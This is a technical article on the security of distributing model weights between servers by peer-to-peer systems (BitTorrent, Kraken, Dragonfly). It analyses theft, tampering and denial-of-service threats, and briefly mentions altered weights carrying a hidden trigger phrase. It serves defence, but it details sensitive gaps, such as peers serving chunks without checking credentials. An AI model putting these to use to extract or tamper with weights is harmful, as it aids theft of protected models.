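# Security of Peer-to-Peer Distribution of Model Weights Inside a Server Fleet

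## Why fleets copy model weights from host to host

Peer-to-peer distribution copies one large file onto many machines by having each machine send the parts it has received to others. Companies that run large AI models use it to load a model onto a fleet, the hundreds or thousands of servers (hosts) that answer users' requests. Uber's Kraken and the open-source system Dragonfly work this way. The method takes almost all of the load off the central store that holds the original file. But it also makes every host a file server for what may be the company's most valuable file, which raises most of the security questions about the method.

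The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model. According to RAND, an American research institute, they encode the model's core capabilities. The software around them is fairly ordinary. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, the weights hold the results of months of engineering, curated data and millions of dollars of computing "in a compact, executable form". Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

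A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, the size that *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) gives for Meta's LLaMA-3 70B. The same paper says that the most advanced multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, can easily exceed 1 TB. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 refers to "multi-terabyte" weights.

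Each host has to keep the weights in its own memory because reading them from a shared copy over the network would be far too slow. To produce each word of an answer, a host's GPUs (the processors that run the model) do arithmetic with a large share of the weights. A 100-gigabit network link carries 12.5 GB a second, so one pass over 140 GB takes about 11 seconds, and an answer of a few hundred words would take about an hour. Operators usually also keep a copy on the host's disk to load from. When a model is too large for one host, a group of hosts splits a copy between them, and each group needs its own.

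The hosts serving a model hold identical copies of its weights. *CloakLM* notes that a model in service stays unchanged across millions of requests, and that its operator may run it on rented chips, in shared data centres and at distant sites. When a new version comes out, every host needs the same new file at about the same time.

### The load on a single store

In the simplest arrangement each host downloads the file from the source store, meaning the registry, model hub or object store that holds the first copy. A post of April 2026 on the blog of the CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Dragonfly project, works through the case of a 130 GB model and 200 hosts:

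- Every host downloads from the store: 200 × 130 GB = 26,000 GB, or 26 TB.
- One machine downloads from the store and the hosts share: about 130 GB.
- Cut in traffic from the store: 1 − 130/26,000 = 99.5%.

The percentage by which sharing reduces downloads from the store depends on the number of hosts, not the size of the model. For N hosts the reduction is 1 − 1/N, so 50 hosts download 98% less (130 GB instead of 6.5 TB), and the percentage rises as the fleet grows. Qi and colleagues use a larger example, in which 500 hosts loading a 1 TB model would download 500 TB from the store without sharing.

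These percentages are calculated, not measured, and they cover only the store's traffic. Every host still has to receive 130 GB. If one of the 200 hosts fetches the store's copy, the other 199 receive a total of 25.87 TB over connections between ordinary hosts instead of from a single well-guarded service.

How much time this saves depends on the store. If the store can send 100 gigabits a second in total, sending 26 TB takes about 35 minutes. Sending a single copy takes about 10 seconds, after which the hosts' own links limit the speed. A big cloud store can send much more, but the CNCF post notes that hubs cap the rate of requests, even from logged-in users, and that operators pay for the same bytes repeatedly. The project's own site, Dragonfly (2025), describes severe congestion and very long downloads when many hosts pull from a central registry at once. It says that content delivery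 networks (caches closer to the hosts) and private links relieve some of this but leave the hosts' spare bandwidth idle. Shared network drives and mirrors of the store also help, but they require more storage and upkeep and risk serving an old version.

Both accounts come from people who promote Dragonfly. A rival system's tests indicate smaller gains in speed than the 99.5% might suggest, so the reduced load on the store is the better-supported benefit. *PeerSync* (2025) reports speeds 2.72 times those of a baseline, 1.79 times those of Dragonfly and 1.28 times those of Kraken, which would put Dragonfly at roughly 1.5 times the baseline and Kraken at roughly 2.1 times. Those tests used container images (packaged software) on small machines at the edge of a network, so the figures may not apply to weights in a data centre.

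### Four hosts and four chunks

Suppose four hosts, A to D, need the same model, and the distribution system splits the file into four chunks, which are fixed-size parts that hosts send and check separately. Each host is a peer because it runs a peer daemon, a background program that downloads, stores and serves chunks. Host A has already fetched all four chunks from the source store, so it is a seed, meaning a peer with the whole file. The four hosts together form the swarm for this file.

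A manifest lists the file's chunks with a digest, or short fingerprint, for each one. A service called the coordinator tracks which peers hold which chunks and gives out their addresses. B's daemon first obtains the manifest, gets A's address from the coordinator, then connects to A and requests a chunk.

If each host can send one chunk and receive one chunk per round, the copying can go like this:

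| Round | Transfers | B holds | C holds | D holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends 1 to B | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | A sends 2 to C; B sends 1 to D | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A sends 3 to D; B sends 1 to C; C sends 2 to B | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | A sends 4 to B; C sends 2 to D; D sends 3 to C | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | A sends 4 to D; B sends 4 to C; D sends 3 to B | all | all | all |

That makes twelve deliveries in five rounds, only five of them by A. If A had made every delivery itself, it would have needed twelve rounds. The gap widens quickly as the swarm grows.

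Two details in the table matter for security. First, B started serving in round 2, when it held a quarter of the file. Real systems go further. In Dragonfly, even the seed passes on each chunk as soon as it arrives, according to the CNCF post. Second, C got only one of its four chunks from the seed. The other three came from B and D, machines with no special standing, so C needs some way to tell whether they sent the right bytes.

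### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any size into a digest of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest. Changing one bit of the input produces a completely different digest, and there is no known practical way to construct a second input that matches a given digest. So when chunk 3 arrives from D, C's daemon computes the chunk's digest and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they differ, the daemon discards the chunk and fetches it from another peer.

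Checksums such as CRC-32 are designed to catch accidental damage, such as from a faulty cable or a bad disk, and don't protect against deliberate changes. CRC-32 has about 4.3 billion possible values, so it misses random damage roughly once in 4.3 billion times, which is acceptable for hardware faults. But its mathematics is simple enough that someone who has altered a chunk can directly calculate four bytes that restore the original checksum.

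Digest checks are only as trustworthy as the manifest, because an attacker who can replace both a chunk and its manifest entry passes the check. Qi and colleagues print a small model's manifest as a container registry stores it, with one SHA-256 digest per file, including one for a weight file of 4,294,967,296 bytes. A peer with only that manifest cannot check any of the weight file until all 4.3 GB have arrived, possibly from a dozen different hosts. Checking chunk by chunk requires someone to produce a manifest with a digest for each chunk.

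Digital signatures protect against false manifests. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. One short signature covers the whole model because the manifest fixes the digests and the digests fix the chunks. Harbor, the registry that Qi and colleagues describe, can refuse to distribute a model without a valid signature. However, that check takes place at the registry, so a host that gets its chunks from a neighbour needs its own check. A valid signature is also not evidence that the weights are good, because it remains valid if someone tampered with them before the publisher signed.

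TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, encrypts a connection and proves the server's identity with a certificate, a small file that ties a name to a public key and is signed by an issuer the client accepts. On the web, usually only the server presents a certificate, but mutual TLS requires the client to present one too. Each end verifies the issuer's signature on the other's certificate, then makes the other end prove that it holds the matching private key, since certificates are public and anyone can copy one.

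When C connects to B over mutual TLS, an eavesdropper sees only encrypted bytes, and a machine without a certificate from the company's issuer can't download any chunks. But if an attacker has broken into B, B's certificate still works, and mutual TLS doesn't stop B from sending bad data. C needs the digests to detect that. Digests alone, however, don't keep a stranger from downloading the weights.

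### Three harms

Theft is the harm that gets the most attention. A thief needs only one complete copy, and a fleet of 200 hosts stores 200. Sharing between hosts adds another way to steal one, because a thief who cannot get into the source store or any host's disk may still be able to request the chunks from a peer over the network.

Developers run filters around a model on their own servers to block dangerous requests, but a thief who steals the weights can run the model without them. For this reason, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* requires stricter safeguards against both misuse and weight theft if a model could assist in the creation of dangerous weapons. The company expects protecting the weights to get harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's latest assessment on ai.rud.is, gives several reasons, including that new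 computing capacity comes online at providers of uneven security, and that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as developers close off legitimate ways to use a model's abilities.

Outside experts rank the danger similarly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first by importance. (Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, as the paper discloses.) Current defences fall short of this threat. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on a RAND scale. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working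 for a government, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

The second harm is replacement, in which a host loads weights that somebody has altered. The altered model might perform badly, or it might behave normally until a particular phrase triggers different behavior. Nobody will spot a few changed numbers among billions by looking. A model package can also contain programs. The manifest that Qi and colleagues print includes a code file alongside the weights, and if a host runs such a file after an attacker has swapped it, the attacker's program runs on that host.

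The third harm is a stopped or delayed deployment, which is most serious when the new version is meant to fix a fault in the old one. A host without weights can't answer requests. An attacker can cause this by disabling the coordinator, or by sending peers bad chunks that they must discard and fetch again. If the hosts then fall back on the source store, it must serve the whole 26 TB at once.

### Four attackers

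Developers tend to describe attackers by who they are. Anthropic, for instance, designs its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and puts state programmes and sophisticated insiders out of scope. For judging a distribution system it is more useful to ask where the attacker stands, because a gang and a government in the same position can send the same messages. Four positions cover most of the ground:

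- The network observer can read traffic between hosts and do nothing else. If peers send chunks unencrypted, watching one full download yields the model. Encryption closes this off, although the observer can still see when a deployment happens and roughly how big the file is.
- The outsider can open connections to peers but holds no credential, such as a certificate. This might be someone who has broken into an unrelated machine on the same internal network. Where peers serve anyone who connects, the outsider can download the weights like any other host. Where they don't, the outsider can still flood them with connections or look for a flaw in the daemon.
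- The compromised peer is a host in the fleet under the attacker's control. It has a valid certificate and usually a full copy of at least one model, so the attacker already has those weights on the machine and only needs to get them out. What remains open is how many other models the peer can request, and whether its neighbours will catch the altered chunks it sends. This position resembles that of the insiders with "persistent access to systems that process model weights" whom Anthropic leaves out of scope.
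- The control-service attacker has taken over the coordinator or the certificate issuer. With the coordinator, the attacker can steer peers towards hostile machines or towards none at all. If the same service also hands out manifests, the attacker can supply false digests to match false chunks, and then only a signature made with a key kept elsewhere would expose the swap. With the issuer, the attacker can make a valid certificate for any machine and so turn an outsider into a peer.

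## How Facebook, Kraken and Dragonfly turn downloaders into servers

How far any of these attackers can get depends on which machine accepts the upload, which one picks the senders for each host, and how early a host begins to send. Facebook adopted BitTorrent, the internet file-sharing protocol, and adjusted the settings to suit its own network. Uber also began with BitTorrent, then wrote its own version, Kraken. Dragonfly, which grew out of Alibaba's container systems, leaves more decisions to a central scheduler.

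### BitTorrent's steps

BitTorrent lets strangers on the internet share a large file without an expensive server. A download resembles the exchange between hosts A to D, with a few additions:

1. The publisher's software creates a small metadata file, which is BitTorrent's manifest. It also contains the address of a tracker, BitTorrent's coordinator.
2. A new peer gets the metadata file by some other route, such as a web page, and contacts the tracker, which adds the newcomer to the list of peers it gives out.
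3. The peer connects to several others, and both ends of each connection list the chunks they hold. Peers usually request the rarest chunks first, so that the swarm doesn't lose a chunk when one machine leaves.
4. After checking a chunk, the peer announces it to its neighbours and sends it to those that request it.

At step 4 the downloader becomes a server, often when it has less than 1% of the file. Some internet users would rather download without uploading, so each BitTorrent peer limits how many others it serves and gives priority to those that upload in return. A company doesn't need that incentive among its own machines because it configures all of them.

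eBay's *BitTorrent for Package Distribution in the Enterprise* gives formulas for the time this saves. Let t be the time to send the whole file from one machine to another, N the number of hosts and R the number of chunks:

- One server sends every copy: t × N
- Hosts pass on the file once they have all of it: t + t × log₂N
- Hosts pass on each chunk as it arrives: t + t × log₂N / R

The logarithm appears because the number of machines holding the file can double in each round. Splitting the file shortens every round to the time it takes to send one chunk. For a 130 GB model, 200 hosts and 100-gigabit links, t, the time to send a single copy, is 10.4 seconds. One server would again need about 35 minutes, and hosts that pass on only complete files would need about 90 seconds. With 32,500 chunks of 4 MB, the logarithmic term shrinks to a few thousandths of a second, so the whole fleet finishes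 in little more than 10.4 seconds. Real systems are slower, since the formulas assume that every link runs at full speed throughout. But the formulas explain why every system in this section has hosts serve before they finish downloading, and so before any host could have checked the complete file.

BitTorrent can also run without a tracker. *Efficient image deployment in cloud environments* (2017) describes a version of OpenStack, an open-source system for running private clouds, that delivers machine images this way. Its peers find each other through a distributed hash table, a directory split among the peers. A machine that needs an image joins the swarm through a short link and sends out segments while it is still downloading, which takes that work off the central catalogue server. An attacker has no tracker to take over, but the operator also has no single place to decide who may join.

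### Facebook's site binary

*Development and Deployment at Facebook*, by Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, describes how the company used BitTorrent in the early 2010s to release the program that ran its website. The binary was about 1.5 GB and contained the web server and the compiled Facebook application. Release engineers pushed a new version every Tuesday afternoon and made smaller pushes twice a day on other workdays.

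Facebook sent a weekly release first to internal servers that only its engineers could reach, then to a few thousand machines serving a small fraction of users, and finally to every server. The servers were in dozens of clusters at four locations. Facebook gave no exact server count in these accounts, but DZone's *Pushing twice daily*, based on a conversation with the company's release manager, refers to "many thousands of servers". The BitTorrent software preferred peers in the same rack or cluster, which kept traffic off the long-distance links. Each server switched to the new version in turn, so the site stayed up.

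Reaching all the servers took roughly 20 minutes, or about 1.25 MB a second for each server. An ordinary gigabit link could have carried the file in 12 seconds. Feitelson and colleagues don't break the 20 minutes down, but long-distance links, deliberate speed limits and a few slow machines could all have contributed. At the same rate, a 140 GB model would take 31 hours, so Facebook's experience shows that the method works for a daily release but is a poor guide to how fast the method can move weights.

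The stages also provided a safeguard independent of BitTorrent. If a release raised alerts on the few thousand machines, engineers fixed it or rolled it back before it reached the rest. The same practice would catch altered weights that perform badly, but probably not a model with a hidden trigger phrase.

### PackageVessel

By 2015 Facebook was also using peer-to-peer transfer for machine-learning models. It treated a model as a kind of configuration, meaning data that changes how running software behaves, and distributed it through a system called Configerator. Tang and colleagues at Facebook described the system in a 2015 paper.

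Small updates travelled down a three-level tree. A leader sent each change to hundreds of observers, and every server ran a proxy connected to one of them. According to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015), a blog summary that shares the paper's title, this last part of the process took about 4.5 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents.

The tree couldn't handle large files. Facebook's later engineering post *Location-Aware Distribution* explains that one machine with a 10-gigabit link could serve a 5 MB file to only about 2,000 clients, and that frequent updates of that size could take tens of seconds to arrive. Sending a 1 GB model to the same 2,000 clients would occupy the link for about 27 minutes.

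Facebook therefore built PackageVessel, which used BitTorrent for the bulk data. A 2016 review, *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, reports that the models Configerator handled ranged from kilobytes to gigabytes, and that PackageVessel kept the system's consistency guarantee that all servers eventually receive updates in the same order. BitTorrent alone doesn't provide this, because hosts finish at different times and may fetch versions out of order.

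The solution was to separate the payload from its metadata, as Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Scalable and Reliable Configuration Distribution at Facebook* explains. A small record of the new version went down the tree in the usual order, and each server then fetched the large file from its peers. This separation also helps security. If the small record includes a digest of the file and reaches every host through a channel the company controls, a host can accept the bulk data from any machine that offers it.

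### Kraken, from upload to serving

Uber needed to distribute container images, which its servers download before they start a service. In the 2019 talk *Kraken*, Wang, Liu and Gibb, three of the system's engineers, said the average image was 1 GB and 10 GB was becoming common. Batch jobs could make around 10,000 hosts pull the same image at once, and host maintenance could move about a thousand different images between machines. The caches Uber had put in front of its central registry couldn't keep up. Uber began using Kraken in early 2018 and came to send all its images through it.

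An image consists of several compressed files, called layers, and a manifest that lists them. Kraken stores each of these files as a blob and uses the blob's digest as its name. Weights can travel as a layer inside an image, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that the method isn't specific to images at all. Uber's *kraken* (2025), the project's documentation, describes the parts that a file passes through:

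1. A developer's build system uploads the image to a proxy, which offers the same interface as an ordinary registry. The proxy sends each layer to an origin. It also sends the image's human-readable name to the build-index, a service that maps names to digests.
2. The origins are Kraken's dedicated seeds. They split the blobs among themselves with a hash ring, a rule that works out from the digest which origin is responsible and moves the work elsewhere if that origin fails. Their disks hold only a cached copy; the permanent one is in a store such as Amazon's S3.
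3. When a host needs the image, its container software contacts the Kraken agent on the same machine as if it were the registry. The agent is Kraken's peer daemon. It fetches the manifest and requests a list of peers from the tracker for every layer the host lacks.
4. The tracker returns 50 peers chosen at random. Agents that already have the whole blob come first in the list, then origins, then agents that are still downloading. The agent works down the list until it has 10 connections.
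5. Connected peers exchange chunks, typically of 4 MB, and an agent can pass on the chunks it has while it collects the rest.

Ranking agents that have finished downloading ahead of origins keeps load off the central machines. As a result, a host in a busy swarm gets most of its data from other ordinary hosts, and a new host first tries agents that have announced they hold the complete file.

The agents decide which chunks to request and from which peers. Wang and colleagues found that a low limit on connections reduced overhead, and that agents performed better when they dropped connections aggressively, because this rebalanced the network. Each agent keeps several requests pending on every connection so that no connection sits idle. For the last few chunks, it sends requests to all its neighbours at once so that one slow peer can't hold up the whole download.

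Facebook favored local peers, but when Uber's engineers tried making agents prefer peers in the same rack, the swarm tended to split into groups with no connection between them. The engineers concluded that a network with capacity to spare didn't need the preference. Local traffic was worth much more to Facebook because it was sending data between four distant locations.

Uber also made a different assumption about who is in the swarm. According to Uber's documentation, BitTorrent has to defend against malicious or badly behaved peers because it was built for an "unpredictable and adversarial environment", whereas Kraken aims for speed in a stable one. The 2019 talk listed "We control all peers" as a design consideration. That describes a fleet fairly well until an attacker compromises one of its hosts, a threat the assumption leaves out.

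### How fast Kraken is

In a test that Wang and colleagues presented, 2,600 hosts downloaded a 3 GB image at the same time. The image had two layers, so there were 5,200 separate downloads. Each agent was capped at 300 MB a second, so no host could finish in less than 10 seconds. The median download took 10 seconds, 99% finished within 18, and the slowest took 32, which the engineers suspected was due to a bad host. According to Uber's documentation, the setup had five trackers and five origins. Five machines sending all 7.8 TB themselves at 300 MB a second each would have needed 87 minutes.

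When Uber released Kraken's code, it announced support for at least 8,000 hosts in a cluster, and it raised that figure to 15,000 in its 2025 documentation. In the abstract for a conference talk in October, Uber engineers Jain and Kalpakchiev (2026) gave Kraken's load as 23 petabytes a day, while Kalpakchiev's biography put it at about 30. The higher figure averages about 350 GB a second, enough to deliver a 140 GB model more than 200,000 times a day.

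The same engineers reported that Kraken delayed Uber's recovery from the failure of an entire region. The system had to distribute over 100,000 images a minute, ten times its previous peak, and couldn't keep up. More capacity alone didn't solve the problem, so the team reworked the caches, changed how many downloads ran in parallel, moved data closer to the hosts and ranked images by how badly the company needed them.

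Another remedy is to copy the files before anyone needs them. Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues found in *Uber's Failover Architecture* that thousands of services saturated the origin servers when they moved at once and pulled their images on demand. Uber now loads several terabytes of images onto the replacement machines while it is still clearing them of other work, which cuts the time to start a service by up to 30%. But the failover system excludes services that need GPUs, so these results concern ordinary software. A company recovering a fleet of model servers would have to move far more data per host.

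The least favourable result for Kraken comes from *FaaSNet* (2021), which describes a rival system for Alibaba's cloud that sends data down trees of virtual machines. In its tests, Kraken took 100.4 seconds to start 128 containers, somewhat longer than the baseline, while FaaSNet took about 6 seconds, making it 16.3 times as fast as Kraken. Kraken was slightly faster than the baseline with 8 or 16 containers but slower with 32 or more. The paper attributes Kraken's slowness to the many connections between peers, which overloaded the virtual machines, and to its need to deliver whole layers.

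Neither problem fully applies to model weights. FaaSNet saves time by starting a container as soon as enough of its data has arrived, but a model server needs essentially all the weights before it can answer a request. GPU hosts also tend to have far more network capacity than small virtual machines. Still, the result shows that peer-to-peer copying can be slower than plain downloads when hosts have little bandwidth to spare. The *PeerSync* tests gave no sign of this, since Kraken ran at about twice the baseline speed.

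### Very large files in Kraken

Uber limits blobs to 20 GB in its own use of Kraken and says it cannot endorse Kraken in production for blobs of 100 GB or more. It recommends splitting files that large into parts of less than 10 GB, so a 140 GB model stored in one file would become at least 15 blobs.

Each agent accepts a limited number of connections per blob, 10 by default, so new downloaders may be unable to connect until some peers finish downloading and become seeds. At the 2019 test's speed of 300 MB a second, a host needs nearly 8 minutes to become a seed for a 140 GB blob but only 33 seconds for a 10 GB one. Splitting the file into smaller blobs therefore produces the first new seeds much sooner, although the total amount of data stays the same.

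Many publishers already split their weights into files of a few gigabytes, so the advice is often easy to follow. But each part has its own digest and its own swarm, so something outside the swarms has to record which parts belong to the same version of the model. If a host combined 14 parts of the new version with one part of the old, every part would still pass its own check. An image manifest solves this by listing all the layers together.

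Kraken's speed limits also need attention. To keep Kraken from saturating the host's network, the sample settings in Uber's configuration guide cap each machine at roughly 200 MB a second for sending and 300 MB for receiving. Peers can receive only what other peers send, so the sending cap limits the average download speed across a swarm. At 200 MB a second, 140 GB takes about 12 minutes, compared with 11 seconds at the full speed of a 100-gigabit link. The guide sets no limit on how many blobs a peer may download at once, so a host fetching all 15 parts together could have 150 connections open.

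### Dragonfly, from model hub to GPU host

Dragonfly has four main components. The manager holds the settings for the whole installation and records which schedulers and seed peers serve which clusters. The scheduler selects the peers from which each host downloads. Seed peers fetch files from the source store, and every other host runs a peer daemon. By default, each scheduler refreshes its settings once a minute, according to Dragonfly's reference configuration. A change that an administrator or an intruder makes in the manager can therefore affect the schedulers within about a minute.

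Dragonfly has long been able to fetch from web servers and from the object stores of the large cloud providers. In 2026 its developers added direct support for two public model hubs, Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope. Madduri, in *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads*, explains that users previously had to convert a hub address into a raw web link, and in doing so lost the login details, the chosen version and the structure of the repository. Now they can give Dragonfly's download tool an address that begins with hf:// or modelscope://. A download then proceeds as follows:

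1. The tool splits the address into the owner, the repository and the file. If the address names only a repository, it gets a list of files from the hub and starts a separate download for each.
2. It sends the hub a short request to confirm that the file exists and find out how long it is. For a private model, an access token accompanies this request and the later ones.
3. If no peer has the file yet, a seed peer fetches it from the hub, while the scheduler works out which hosts should download from which.
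4. The host's daemon pulls chunks from its assigned peers, known as parents, and reports the size of each chunk and the time it took to the scheduler.
5. Once the host has a chunk, the scheduler can assign it as a parent to others that need the same chunk.

In step 1, the tool gives every file in a repository its own hf:// or modelscope:// address. These addresses keep each file tied to the token and the hub's rules for handling it, which a simpler plain web link would not do.

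Users can also request a particular revision of a model, so that hosts that download on different days get the same version. This is weaker than Kraken's naming scheme, which computes a blob's name from its content, so one name can never refer to two different files. A hub address refers to whatever the hub stores there, and on most hubs the owner can move a label such as "v2.0" to new files.

The older object-store support is probably more relevant than the hubs to a company that serves its own secret model. Madduri also describes a setup for networks without internet access, in which staff load the seed peer from a connected staging area and the other hosts copy from it. Those hosts never need a route to the outside, which makes it harder to send stolen weights out.

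Madduri expects hosts to receive data at close to the full speed of their links after the first fetch, but supports this with calculations, not timings. Dragonfly has published more detail on how the scheduler chooses parents. In a system designed by researchers from Dalian University of Technology, Ant Group and Alibaba Cloud, each peer measures delay by sending small probes to targets that the scheduler assigns. A machine-learning model uses these measurements and the reports from step 4 to predict the bandwidth between pairs of hosts. Dragonfly runs the predictions on separate machines so they don't slow scheduling, and several schedulers share the delay data.

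All of these measurements come from the peers. A compromised peer could report that an honest neighbour is slow, and two compromised peers could report excellent speeds from each other, which might draw more hosts to them. The scheduler needs a defence against false reports if the operator expects any hosts to be compromised.

Dragonfly has also written its own transfer protocol, the *Vortex Protocol* (2025), which supports chunks of up to 1 GiB, about 250 times the usual size in Kraken. Larger chunks mean less bookkeeping for a terabyte-scale model. But a host has to receive a whole chunk before it can check it, so it has to discard more data when a chunk is bad.

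### A tree, a scheduler or a random graph

Uber's engineers considered three ways of arranging the peers before they built Kraken, and the choice determines how much information the central component needs.

| Arrangement | Example | What the central component decides | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Facebook's Location-Aware Distribution (LAD) | Each host's parent | Every subscriber and its place in the tree |
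| Central scheduling | Dragonfly | Which peers send to each host | Who holds which chunks, and how fast the connections are |
| Random graph | Kraken | Which peers a host may contact | Who holds or is downloading each blob |

LAD replaced the distribution tree that Configerator had used. A proxy on each machine subscribes to the updates it needs, and the distributor instructs an existing member of LAD's tree to add the new machine as a child. The parent then notifies the child of updates, and the child requests the content from it. If the parent doesn't have the content yet, it fetches it from its own parent. Keeping the distributor out of the bulk transfers let it handle about 40,000 subscribers, up from 2,500, and raised the maximum file size from 5 MB to 100 MB.

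A model is more than a thousand times larger than that, and trees work poorly for large files. Wang and colleagues objected that the number of branches limits the speed. If every parent has three children, each child gets a third of the parent's sending capacity, so copying 140 GB over 100-gigabit links takes 34 seconds instead of 11. About two-thirds of the hosts are at the bottom of the tree and send nothing, which is an advantage for security because they don't have to accept connections from other hosts.

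Because each host in the tree depends on a single parent, a compromised machine near the top could withhold an update from the entire branch below it. LAD also passes update notices from parent to child, so those hosts might not know that they had missed anything. Facebook found that engineers had trouble working out which machines had sent or received a given piece of data, which someone investigating a theft would also need to know.

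Central scheduling can in theory produce the fastest distribution, because one component has all the information. The early version of Dragonfly was the most centralised, with one or a few "supernodes" coordinating the transfer of every 4 MB chunk. Sending a 130 GB model to 200 hosts this way takes 6.5 million transfers, so finishing within a minute would require more than 100,000 decisions a second. In its documentation, Uber still criticises Dragonfly for this and predicts that it will slow down as files and clusters grow. The criticism fits the supernodes better than the current design, which has multiple schedulers and leaves the chunk transfers to the daemons once they have their parents.

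Kraken's trackers do less. They list which hosts have which data and hand out random selections from that list, so each host ends up with about the same number of connections. With 10 connections per host, data can reach any of 2,600 hosts in about four steps. Simulations suggested that such a network would run at about 80% of the maximum speed. Uber also gives about 80% as the theoretical minimum, but 60% for the current software. Kraken therefore gives up some speed in return for simpler trackers that handle failures well.

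An attacker who has taken over the central component would misdirect hosts by naming a hostile parent in LAD, assigning hostile peers in Dragonfly, or returning 50 of the attacker's own addresses in Kraken. Even without interfering, the attacker learns which hosts hold a given model. Dragonfly's scheduler exposes the most detail, including the speed of the connections between those hosts.

The arrangements differ more when the attacker has only one ordinary host. A parent in a tree supplies everything its children receive. In a Kraken swarm of 2,600 hosts, a given host has about a 2% chance of appearing in any one list of 50 peers, and an agent that connects to it normally has nine other connections. The attacker can make a connection slightly more likely by announcing that the host has the whole file, which moves it to the front of every list that includes it.

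The central component can fill all of these roles without handling the weights. An operator can therefore run trackers or schedulers on machines that never hold a chunk, and a break-in there would not by itself give the attacker the model.

### How long a host keeps serving

A host continues to serve after its own download has ended, and in Kraken new downloaders are then more likely to use it as a source. Two timers determine how long this lasts. An agent has to keep announcing itself to the tracker, which leaves a peer out of its lists once the peer's announcement expires. Kraken also removes a completed blob that has gone unread for a set period, the "time to idle", which restarts each time another host reads the blob.

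In its published configuration, Dragonfly's scheduler keeps a record of each peer for 30 days and restarts that period whenever another host downloads from the peer, so the record may never expire for a model in regular demand. An earlier version of the configuration set the limit at 24 hours. If a host stops announcing itself, the scheduler deletes the host's own record one hour after its last announcement.

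When a peer's record expires, the scheduler stops sending other hosts to it. The file stays on the disk until the peer daemon deletes it under its own settings, and the copy in the GPUs' memory stays as long as the host serves the model.

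## Who can download the weights from a peer

A host possesses a model's weights when it has a copy on disk or in GPU memory. It serves them when a program on the host sends that copy to other machines on request. In peer-to-peer distribution, every host that possesses the weights also serves them, so an attacker may be able to get a copy with just a network request, without breaking into a host.

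A single source store can check every request in one place, but in a peer-to-peer system every peer runs a daemon that answers requests, and all of these daemons have to apply the same rules. Dragonfly, Kraken and Spegel (a peer-to-peer tool for container images) can each restrict some kinds of access, but none of them appears to check whether a host is allowed to download the particular file it requests.

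### Fifty hosts on a network of 2,000

Let H be the set of hosts a company has authorised to hold a model. Suppose H contains 50 GPU hosts on an internal network of 2,000 machines, most of which run websites, databases and batch jobs.

If every host downloads from the source store and the store checks credentials, an attacker has to take over one of the 50 hosts, steal a credential or break into the store to get the weights. If the 50 hosts also send chunks to any machine that requests them, the attacker can get a complete copy from any machine that can reach one of those hosts. Without internal firewalls, all 2,000 machines can, which is 40 times the number of hosts.

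Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising each machine in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of compromising at least one is 4.9% for the 50 hosts (1 − 0.999^50) and 86% for the whole network of 2,000 machines (1 − 0.999^2000). Real break-ins aren't independent, because one flaw often exposes many machines at once, so these numbers only illustrate how much the size of the group matters.

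Firewalls reduce the group of machines that can download the weights, but they have to cover all 50 hosts in H. Each one has the whole file, so a machine that can reach just one of them can download all of it. The group can also grow if a batch host downloads the model by mistake. That host starts offering the chunks too, and machines that could reach none of the original 50 may be able to reach it.

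To refuse such requests, a peer daemon must be able to check whether the requester belongs to H. The source store's access rules contain this information. The daemon would need either its own copy of those rules or a permission from the requester that it can verify. Either one would have to cover each model separately.

### How a cached file loses its permissions

Suppose a company keeps a model in a private repository on a hub and distributes it with a peer-to-peer system:

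1. The first peer presents an access token to the hub. The hub checks the token and sends the file.
2. The peer daemon stores the chunks under an identifier, which doesn't include the token.
3. Another host asks the coordinator for peers that have the file and receives the first peer's address.
4. That host sends the first peer the identifier and a chunk number. The first peer finds the chunk on its disk and sends it.

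The hub decided only that the first peer could have the file. Nothing in step 4 gives it an opportunity to refuse anyone else.

In the source code of Dragonfly's client, the function that downloads a chunk from the source store takes the file's address, the request headers and any credentials for an object store or model hub. The function that downloads a chunk from a parent takes none of these. It sends the parent a host ID, a task ID (Dragonfly's identifier for a file) and the chunk number.

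The identifier has to leave out credentials, or hosts with different credentials could never share a file. Object stores often grant access through temporary links that contain a signature and an expiry time, and each host may receive a different link to the same file. According to Dragonfly's interface definition, Dragonfly can remove fields such as "Signature" and "Expires" from the address before it computes the task ID. By default, it removes the equivalent fields for several large cloud stores. All the hosts then join the same swarm, but the removed fields are the ones the store checks to control access to the file.

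Someone using Dragonfly's download tool as intended may never notice this, because the tool's first request to the hub, described in the CNCF post, should fail without a valid token. But the check runs on the downloader's own machine, so an attacker can write a program that skips it and contacts the peers directly.

Permissions can be lost in the same way on a single host. Kubernetes (2025), the project behind the most widely used system for running containers across many hosts, describes two programs that need the same private image. The first supplies a credential, and the host downloads the image. The second supplies none, but if it is assigned to the same host with the setting "IfNotPresent", the host runs the copy on its disk. Version 1.33 added an experimental check for this. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-2535*, an administrator can require hosts to verify credentials again for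 every cached image, or exempt images on a list.

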